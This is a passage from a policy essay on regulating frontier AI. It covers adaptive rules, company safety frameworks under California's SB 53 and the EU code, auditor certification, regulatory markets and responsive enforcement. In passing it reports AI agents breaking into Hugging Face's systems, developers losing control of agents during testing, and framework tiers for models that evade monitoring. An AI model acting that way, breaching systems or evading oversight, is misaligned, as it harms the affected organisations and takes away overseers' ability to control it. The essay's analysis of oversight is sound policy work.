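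The NIH issued guidelines based on this approach on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and prohibited six kinds of experiment. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding, but private companies did not have to follow them.

That same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed it, and in July the council asked for a pause on work at P3 or above. The city appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer but no one who did this research. They questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions somewhat stricter than the NIH's, with a city committee to oversee it. The council made the conditions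 law the following month. The law applied to everyone in the city, including privately funded researchers, whom the federal guidelines did not cover.

The federal rules hindered research while they were in force. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. A rival group working with the company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and succeeded first.

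Meanwhile, scientists tested the fears behind the guidelines. In June 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, could not become an epidemic germ. NIH researchers then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. From January 1979 the NIH exempted about a third of experiments from the guidelines, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, gave the public more seats on its advisory committee. In 1980 the NIH reduced most work with K-12 to basic precautions, and in 1982 it lifted the outright prohibitions, though the committee refused to make the rules wholly voluntary.

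NIH officials could loosen the rules quickly because the rules were conditions of funding. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject but passed none, so there was no statute to repeal. Officials also funded experiments to test whether the precautions were necessary, instead of waiting for accidents. Critics could fairly object that biologists had an interest in the answer, which is one reason the public seats mattered.

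The history of recombinant DNA rules is a limited guide for AI, for two reasons. Most researchers in 1974 depended on a few public funders, and few companies could profit by ignoring the pause. The bacterial strain K-12 also stayed much the same from year to year, so evidence about it remained valid, whereas a test that finds one AI model safe is weak evidence about its successor. A regulator could therefore relax duties for a tested model, or for a level of ability that many tests have shown to be harmless, but not for frontier AI in general.

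### Planned adaptive regulation and radical optionality

Planned adaptive regulation means rules whose makers decide in advance when to review them and what evidence to gather. Under the US Clean Air Act, a long-running example, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. When it first limited fine particles in 1997, opponents disputed the two main studies behind the limit. An independent institute reanalysed the studies' data and largely confirmed their findings in 2000. The agency has often missed its deadline, but citizens can sue to enforce it. Nobody has an equally clear way to force the European Commission to revise its computing threshold.

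GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive rules as the default for emerging technologies, but warns that companies may react to them by circumvention or backlash. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, sets out a detailed design for the EU:

- **Modular rules.** Legislators would keep basic definitions and rights in the statute and let officials change technical parts, such as thresholds, by faster procedures.
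- **Continuous data.** Companies would report in a form that computers can read. Only two of the eight EU digital laws he studied require this, according to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*.
- **Several triggers.** A group of member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population could demand a review, ending the Commission's monopoly. Certain measurements, such as a high number of harmful incidents, would also start one automatically.
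- **Institutional memory.** Expert bodies would keep a public record of each change and the reasons for it.

Companies could manipulate some of these triggers. If a rise in reported incidents leads to stricter rules, developers have a reason to report fewer, and honest developers suffer most. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting reports trigger a review without determining its outcome, and by also using evidence that developers don't control, such as victims' reports or outside test results. The EU's AI Office already gathers some of this information. In November 2026, it presented a survey of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

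Uncertainty is the other main objection. A company that cannot tell what the rules will be in two years may delay an investment, and small firms can least afford lawyers to follow the changes. Schrepel replies that rules can change without undermining legal certainty, provided companies know what could prompt a change and what procedure it would follow. He adds that outdated rules cost money too, and that adaptive rules can be relaxed, as the NIH's were. He concedes that regulators cannot observe products that were never developed because of a rule. Surveys of entrepreneurs and comparisons between countries would reveal only some of them.

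A more cautious proposal, "radical optionality", would build the government's ability to regulate advanced AI while postponing most restrictions. Bullock (2026), who developed it with Christoph Winter at the Institute for Law & AI, would start with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, secure information sharing, and reforms to how governments hire and contract AI experts. Bullock argues that these measures improve safety with little harm to innovation. People who are convinced that frontier AI is already too dangerous will think this is not enough. Libertarians may expect officials with new powers to find reasons to use them, and Bullock admits he cannot promise that they won't.

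Postponing restrictions works only if the government can impose them in time. Bullock's essay appeared on 6 July 2026, and by 11 July OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. At the time, California's officials could not demand a report or order a pause in testing. In November, the state's agencies recommended a standby power to cap self-improving AI. That would be a more usable option because legislators would have decided in advance who may use it and when.

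## Sharing the work of regulation with AI companies and auditors

Officials who hold a power in reserve still have to know when to use it, and most of the people who could tell them work for AI developers. Regulators in other industries have dealt with the same problem by making companies do part of the regulating. The law requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan, test whether the plan works, publish some of the results and let an outsider check them, but leaves the details to the company. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and it puts Teubner's reflexive law into practice.

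Frontier AI pushes governments to share regulatory work with companies and auditors more than most technologies do, as *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, and published science helps to predict the result. Frontier developers keep their methods secret, outside researchers cannot afford to build comparable models, and no established science predicts what a larger model will be able to do. Outsiders who test a model through its public interface cannot see how often users ask a dangerous question, which filters shaped the answer, or whether the company changed the model after the test.

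### Planning duties in other industries

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the conditions for this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Regulators can prescribe equipment or methods if companies are much alike. If officials can measure results, such as tonnes of smoke, they can set a limit and let companies choose their methods. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when they differ and officials cannot easily measure the result. Catastrophic risk from AI fits that description, since nobody can directly measure the probability of a disaster.

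One of their cases was meat safety. In 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected more than 700 people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. Government inspectors had been judging meat by sight and smell, which cannot reveal bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether staff kept to it. The department also tested for salmonella itself, so it did not have to rely on the plants' records alone.

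The best-known measurement of the effect comes from pollution regulation. Fourteen American states passed laws that required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals, though some, including Massachusetts, did not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in the fourteen states with similar ones elsewhere. Releases fell by roughly 30 percent more in states with the laws, but the difference lasted only about six years.

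That is a large effect for a requirement to plan. It probably faded because managers found the easiest savings first, though they may also have stopped taking the exercise seriously. The data may also overstate the effect, because factories reported their own releases and could stop reporting once they used less than a set amount of a chemical. Bennear later estimated that this gap in reporting could account for as much as 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. A planning law for AI may likewise do most of its good early, so a legislature that passes one should use those years to build a stronger regime.

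### The nuclear industry inspects itself

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had written memos about the danger, but no warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

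The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its inspectors, joined by staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so those whose plants are badly run have to face colleagues who know the grades. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and ties premiums to the grades.

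Joseph Rees described how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could close them all. Emergency automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO was not the only reason for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same years and every shutdown cost the owner money.

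At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the owner's directors had seen that the regulator would act. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

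A federal appeals court also limited how far the NRC could rely on the industry. In 1982 Congress had told the NRC to issue rules on training plant staff, but the NRC relied on INPO's voluntary accreditation instead. The court held in 1990 that this did not satisfy the statute, and the NRC had to write a binding rule. INPO and the NRC also both failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel.

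AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' reasons to watch each other, since one company's incident can affect the whole industry. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed its visa incident, the White House made demands of all AI developers. But American power companies in the 1980s mostly served separate territories and could tell each other what had gone wrong without losing customers, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers and engineers. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, not to inspect and grade its members. There was also no agency comparable to the NRC that could close an AI laboratory.

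### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work, because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

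MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both fatal crashes, changed during that work. Boeing first let it move the tail's horizontal surface by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, extended the system to low speeds, and let a single sensor trigger it. FAA officials who approved pilots' training did not know about these changes when they agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the manuals. Boeing's authorised employees knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the system in a simulator, with results the pilot called catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives published these findings in 2020.

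In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees authorised to act for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. These employees had a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, and limited what the FAA could delegate on new safety-critical systems before checking the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots.

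Delegation failed here even though the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, which gave it far more power over Boeing than any American agency has over an AI developer. The FAA lost that advantage in practice because its specialists were judging a design that Boeing had since changed. AI developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes aircraft, so a regulator that relies on a company's assessment has to know which version the company assessed.

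### Safety frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53 is an almost pure example of management-based regulation. A large frontier developer must explain how it decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights, and manages models that only its own staff use. No official approves the contents, but the developer must follow what it wrote. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

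OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework for the EU. It describes three tiers of danger for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex work and can reliably escape detection, even when staff monitor its written reasoning. It reaches the third if it outperforms the best experts and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control.

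OpenAI tests models before release to see whether they have reached a new tier, and it promises not to deploy one whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It decides what is acceptable by "holistic judgment" and says it "may" ask outside experts. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, its fourth category, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Its lawyers oversee changes to the framework, and material changes go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

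Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty, because nobody knows how to measure a model's tendency to try to escape control as reliably as a food plant measures cooking temperature. But vague promises are also harder to break, so punishing companies for departing from their own rules exposes developers that make precise commitments to more legal risk than those that make loose ones. Only a minimum standard set from outside the company removes the advantage of promising little.

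Another limit of publication is that rivals and attackers can read whatever the state can. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a confidential national register in 2023. Developers would tell the government how much computing and data went into each advanced model, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. Officials could quickly stop sales of a model by suspending its registration.

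### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 more than once. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal document. The group said that this rating required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

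OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that had both high cyber risk and the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It said it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the text ambiguous at all. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

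Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. SB 53 contains no such rule. If a company can decide what its own promise means in the document announcing a release, it can make almost any release comply. OpenAI's staff may always have intended the company's reading, but OpenAI should have published the clarification before the model was ready to ship.

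The second complaint, in September, is stronger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, *Fortune*, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under its May framework for any major model released since, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

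The missing tier for cyberattacks may be only a formal omission, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the older framework, a level that closely resembles the third tier of the new one. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment of loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the risk assessments they carry out under their framework, and OpenAI's own document identifies the May framework as the one that counts in California. OpenAI could still point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", or that its tests of AI self-improvement cover part of the same risk. Neither answer would explain why Astra's safety report doesn't include the result for loss of control, the danger that had made headlines in July.

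Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* in February that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. One merit of the low floor is that a small nonprofit with no access to OpenAI could compare two public documents and find a gap between them.

California's attorney general later made a related accusation in court. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas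 with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, but they describe a regulator that depends on a company for the facts and has no inspectors of its own.

### Writing and signing the EU's Code of Practice

The EU also uses company-written frameworks, but officials have had more say in their content. The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms and requires the AI Office to encourage a code that spells them out. Independent academics and other experts chaired the drafting, which began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The chairs published three drafts for comment and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after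 the statutory deadline.

The Commission and the member states judged the code adequate just before the duties took effect that August. Companies that do not sign have the same duties but must prove compliance in another way, and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among about two dozen early signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

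Developers of the most powerful models make ten commitments under the safety chapter. They write a framework, identify and analyse serious risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, apply safeguards and report on each model to the AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside assessors. The AI Office can also demand documents and test models itself, which gives European officials ways to check a framework that Californian officials lack.

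Critics thought companies had too much influence over the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that the chairs had invited model developers to separate workshops while most other participants could only submit comments and vote on questions online. The chairs needed to know what developers could do, so some private discussion was hard to avoid. Publishing a record of what each company asked for and which changes followed would have let outsiders judge the result.

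### California certifies the checkers

A company's published framework is of limited use if only the company can tell whether it is being followed. Newsom therefore signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, *SB 813*, the state's Government Operations Agency will certify independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, 2026).

The agency has to consider whether an applicant for certification has enough technical staff, can explain its methods, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It also has to set procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent facts, neglect their own cybersecurity or lose their independence. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards. Certified organisations report each year on their methods and funding, and may black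 out trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why.

The act does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Earlier versions went further. One would have created a commission to write a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard, according to the California State Assembly. The first version, in 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. In the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That is a sensible compromise, because a good audit can help a developer in court without making it immune.

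CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the companion law, under which, from January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling any audit needed to comply with California law. Members of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a firm that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version instead imposes a general duty to avoid relationships that would impair independence, which is easier to satisfy and harder to enforce than those bans.

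Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because separate California rules could conflict with standards still being developed elsewhere. OpenAI supported both bills. For now the laws create a supply of qualified auditors but little demand for them, since SB 53 does not require frontier developers to be audited. The November recommendations from California's agencies would create that demand by making outside verification mandatory.

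Under SB 813, verification organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. There is good evidence that this condition is too weak. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when actual pollution was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists persuaded the state's regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of the factories in an experiment. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited then polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

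Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report favourable readings even without a bonus, because they could expect a factory to choose someone else the next year if they reported the truth. California could copy most of the remedy tried there by collecting fees from developers and assigning the verifiers itself. Rechecking an audit is harder for AI than for factory emissions, but officials could plant a flaw in a model to test whether verifiers find it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. A state that ran such trials would learn which verifiers were competent and how much access they needed.

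### Competition among private regulators

Hadfield would give private bodies a much larger role. She developed the idea of regulatory markets with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and later advised California on its November recommendations. A regulatory market would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. For biological weapons, it might be that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build one than existing tools already do.
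2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which designs its own tests and requirements for reaching that outcome.
3. Every AI developer has to hire one of them and follow its rules. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the state.
4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

Hadfield compares this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers while the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. But the Authority has no competitors, and she thinks competition is essential. Investors would pay for better ways to test and control AI, as they pay for other inventions, and the government would have to judge results instead of specifying methods. She argues that elected officials would again decide how much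 risk is acceptable, a decision that now falls to the companies.

Developers might shop for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator risks losing its licence, and with it all its business, and that rival regulators have an incentive to expose it. She claims only that private regulators would probably be no more prone to capture by industry than public regulators, who have small budgets and often hope for industry jobs.

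Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. The SEC recognised several competing agencies, banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many investors could legally buy only securities with high grades. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. The SEC did not drive the large agencies out of the business, and once much of the financial system relied on them, the threat to withdraw recognition was hard to believe.

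Hadfield's design differs by requiring the government to measure results. That works for driverless cars, where crashes are frequent enough to count. Engineered epidemics are too rare for the government to judge a private regulator that way, so it would have to examine the tests themselves, with technical staff it mostly lacks. Private regulators of frontier AI would also have very few customers. If six developers train nearly all frontier models and three private regulators compete for them, each regulator could lose half its income when one developer leaves. The proposal seems better suited to the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring or medicine than to frontier developers.

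### Auditors by the end of December

The federal government has chosen a faster, looser version. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

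The auditors will therefore start work a month before anyone has defined the standards they will audit against. This order makes some sense, because auditors can begin by learning how a company works, and a firm date gets people hired. But six companies will choose their own auditors within weeks, from a profession with no licensing, and California does not have to publish its criteria for verifiers until May. The companies have promised to meet the deadline, but missing it would not break any law. If the January standards are specific and someone outside the companies reads the auditors' reports, the accord could give federal officials their first regular view inside the laboratories. Otherwise it may mainly reassure the public.

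In his November announcement, California Governor Newsom accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The criticism also applies to SB 53 as Newsom signed it, which is presumably why his agencies want the state to set the baseline.

### Capture, box-ticking and career moves

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, even without bribery. Economists call this capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies care more about their own regulation than the public does, and so put more effort into shaping it. Officials who learn a subject from the industry can also come to share its assumptions without noticing.

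Box-ticking is easier to see. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, members of Congress read the spill plan that BP had filed for the Gulf of Mexico. It listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and one scientist it named as an adviser had died years before. Other oil companies had filed almost identical plans, written by the same contractor, and the federal regulator had approved them. AI companies could just as easily hire one consultancy to write all their frameworks. An official could check whether anyone uses a plan by picking a scenario from it and asking the staff to carry out the response.

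AI policy also depends on a small group of experts who move between governments, research institutes and companies. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, include typical examples. Michael Chen, who worked on the report with Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier worked on AI policy in the White House, is now at OpenAI.

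Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, and led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute before joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. A campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card*, complains that he is one of only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. A committee of the nonprofit foundation's board reviews material changes to OpenAI's safety framework, so nearly all the directors it answers to also have a duty to the business.

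None of this shows that anyone acted badly, and banning such moves would do harm. INPO relied on staff from other companies' plants because they knew where to look, and an emergency office with no former AI researchers would struggle to read an incident report. But people may soften their judgement of a possible future employer, often without intending to. Waiting periods help with the clearest cases, so California was wrong to drop the 12-month bans from AB 1405. For the rest, officials and auditors can publish their past employers and job negotiations, and agencies can pay well enough that fewer officials need to leave.

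### Signs of real self-regulation

A serious safety programme and one that exists for show can produce the same documents. The difference shows in what the company does when safety requires it to give something up.

| What to ask | Sign that the programme is real | Sign that it is cosmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Has it ever changed a decision? | Dated records of tests stopped and releases delayed | Every review ends in approval, on schedule |
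| Who interprets the rules? | The company publishes clarifications before they matter | The company explains an awkward rule after a release |
| Who chooses the checker? | An outside body assigns it or must approve its dismissal | The company picks it and can quietly replace it |
| What can the checker see? | The current model, internal records and staff | Documents that the company selected |
| What happens after a bad finding? | A deadline, then a report to someone with power to act | Another meeting |
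| Who else can contradict the company? | Victims, employees and officials with their own tests | Nobody |

Counting incidents is a poor substitute for these questions. A developer that admits to 80 losses of control may be reckless, or may be looking harder than a competitor that admits to none. A better measure is the share of a company's serious failures that it finds before outsiders do. By this standard, OpenAI did badly in July, because Hugging Face detected the intruder first. Anthropic did better with its own break-ins, although it found the fourth one seven months late.

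## Answering breaches, from persuasion to sanctions

Officials who find that a company's safety programme exists mainly on paper have to decide how hard to respond. Punishing every breach leads well-meaning managers to become defensive and share less information, but the worst companies ignore regulators who only persuade. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion, escalate if the company does not fix the problem, and ease off once it does.

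### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the possible responses as a pyramid, with the widest layer where regulators should handle the most cases. Their example had six rungs, starting from the bottom:

1. **Persuasion.** An inspector explains the problem and the company agrees to fix it.
2. **Warning letter.** The regulator puts the breach on record and states what will follow.
3. **Civil penalty.** The company pays a fine.
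4. **Criminal penalty.** Prosecutors charge the company or its managers.
5. **Licence suspension.** The company stops the activity until it satisfies the regulator.
6. **Licence revocation.** The company loses the right to operate.

A second pyramid ranked ways of regulating a whole industry. Governments would first let companies regulate themselves. If that failed, they would try "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, an official approves them, and the state punishes breaches. They would then move to ordinary regulation, first with punishments that officials could choose to impose and then with automatic ones. California's SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation without the official approval.

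They also wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that someone would notice if officials stayed at the bottom of the pyramid out of friendship with the industry.

### When cooperation pays

The theory behind the pyramid came partly from the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 described enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The company chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to persuade or punish. The numbers here are invented, and higher numbers are better.

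| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | Company 3, regulator 3 | Company 0, regulator 5 |
| **Company evades** | Company 5, regulator 0 | Company 1, regulator 1 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading the rules, no matter what the regulator does. The regulator does better by punishing, for example by fining a careful company over a paperwork slip and claiming credit for toughness. Each ends up with a payoff of 1, although both could have had 3.

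The result changes if the regulator and the company expect to meet again. Suppose that after each encounter there is a probability *p* of another, and that the regulator persuades until the company first evades, then punishes it in every later encounter.

Company's total from complying = 3 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Company's total from evading = 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The company does better by complying when *p* is above one half. At 0.9 it gets 30 by complying and 14 by evading, while at 0.25 it gets 4 by complying and 5.3 by evading. The same calculation applies to a regulator tempted to punish a cooperative company. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred a more forgiving regulator, who returns to persuasion as soon as the company complies. Forgiveness raises the threshold to two thirds in this example, because a company can evade in one round and comply again in the next.

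The threshold also depends on the sanction. If *s* is the company's payoff in each round after it evades, the company does better by complying when *p* is greater than 2 ÷ (5 − *s*).

| Sanction | Company's payoff per round (*s*) | Chance of meeting again at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine | 4 | None is high enough |
| Heavy fines | 1 | Over 50 percent |
| Suspension of business | −15 | Over 10 percent |

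A company that can absorb the fine will evade the rules no matter how often the inspector visits. When suspension is a real threat, nearly every company does better by settling early, so the regulator seldom has to suspend anyone and can spend its time on advice. The threat works even if managers think suspension is unlikely. If they expect suspension one time in ten and a small fine otherwise, the average payoff is 2.1, and complying is the better choice when the chance of meeting the regulator again exceeds 69 percent.

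Managers assume that a regulator whose only serious sanction is revocation will not close a company over a modest breach. Intermediate sanctions make the threat of enforcement believable.

The model assumes that the regulator always notices evasion and that the company cares about later rounds. A frontier developer that expects to gain a decisive lead within two or three generations of AI models may care very little about later rounds.

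### Tests of the theory

Braithwaite and the criminologist Toni Makkai studied 410 Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s. They interviewed the homes' directors and compared government inspectors' ratings on 31 standards across two inspections, roughly two years apart. Compliance improved in homes whose inspectors condemned the breach but treated the staff as people who would put it right. It worsened where inspectors treated staff as wrongdoers, and homes with lenient inspectors also did worse than the homes that improved. In a companion study of the same homes, directors' estimates of how severe the punishment would be barely predicted whether their homes complied.

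The research supports a particular manner at the bottom of the pyramid. It provides much less evidence about escalation, because Australian officials rarely used strong sanctions against nursing homes at the time. The researchers also could not randomly assign inspectors to homes, so some of the difference may come from the homes themselves.

Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested escalation more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They surveyed 999 large Australian businesses and examined those that had dealt with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's investigators. They measured tit-for-tat responsiveness, in which officials became tougher or softer as the company did, and restorative responsiveness, in which officials tried to repair the harm and the relationship. Tit for tat had a slight association with better behaviour, and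 restorative treatment was associated with better attitudes, but neither was associated with both. Managers were reporting their own conduct, which they had reason to describe favourably, and a survey cannot show whether the officials' treatment came before the behaviour and attitudes or after them.

In 2009, Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk found that inspectors at the Dutch food safety authority chose different responses to similar cases, and that business owners often understood a response differently from how the inspector meant it. This is a practical obstacle to tit for tat, which depends on the business reading the inspector's response correctly.

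These results modestly support using the pyramid to regulate large numbers of ordinary businesses. None of the researchers studied an industry with only about six companies, or one in which a single breach might be catastrophic.

### Really responsive regulation

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that officials who respond only to a company's cooperativeness miss most of what matters. They would have regulators respond to five things:

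- the company's attitudes and culture, including whether it is able to comply;
- the institutions around the regulator, such as courts, ministers and other agencies;
- the way different tools interact, since a threat of prosecution can spoil an advisory visit;
- the regulator's own performance;
- changes in the industry and its risks.

Their main example was fishing in British waters, where skippers landed fish illegally and inspectors caught few of them. Escalating the response to known offenders does nothing about those nobody has found. They also objected to climbing the pyramid step by step when the potential harm is catastrophic, or when pressure from competitors matters more to a company than its regulator's actions.

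Several of these criticisms apply to AI developers. In July 2026 OpenAI had not noticed what its own agents were doing, so an inspector who judged the company by its willingness to cooperate would have learned little about the danger. Developers also face several authorities at once. A concession made to the AI Office in Brussels can become evidence in San Francisco, which discourages the frank discussion that persuasion needs.

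Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, raised a fairness problem with choosing sanctions by the offender's attitude. Two companies can commit the same breach and receive different penalties, and a company that defends itself in good faith can look uncooperative. Published criteria for escalation would reduce these risks but leave officials somewhat less flexibility.

Parker described a "compliance trap" in 2006, drawing on evidence from the same Australian competition agency. Business leaders who do not believe that a law is morally right treat tough enforcement as persecution, and their political allies may then weaken the regulator. In the older "deterrence trap", a fine large enough to deter may be more than the company can pay, or may mostly hurt its employees and customers.

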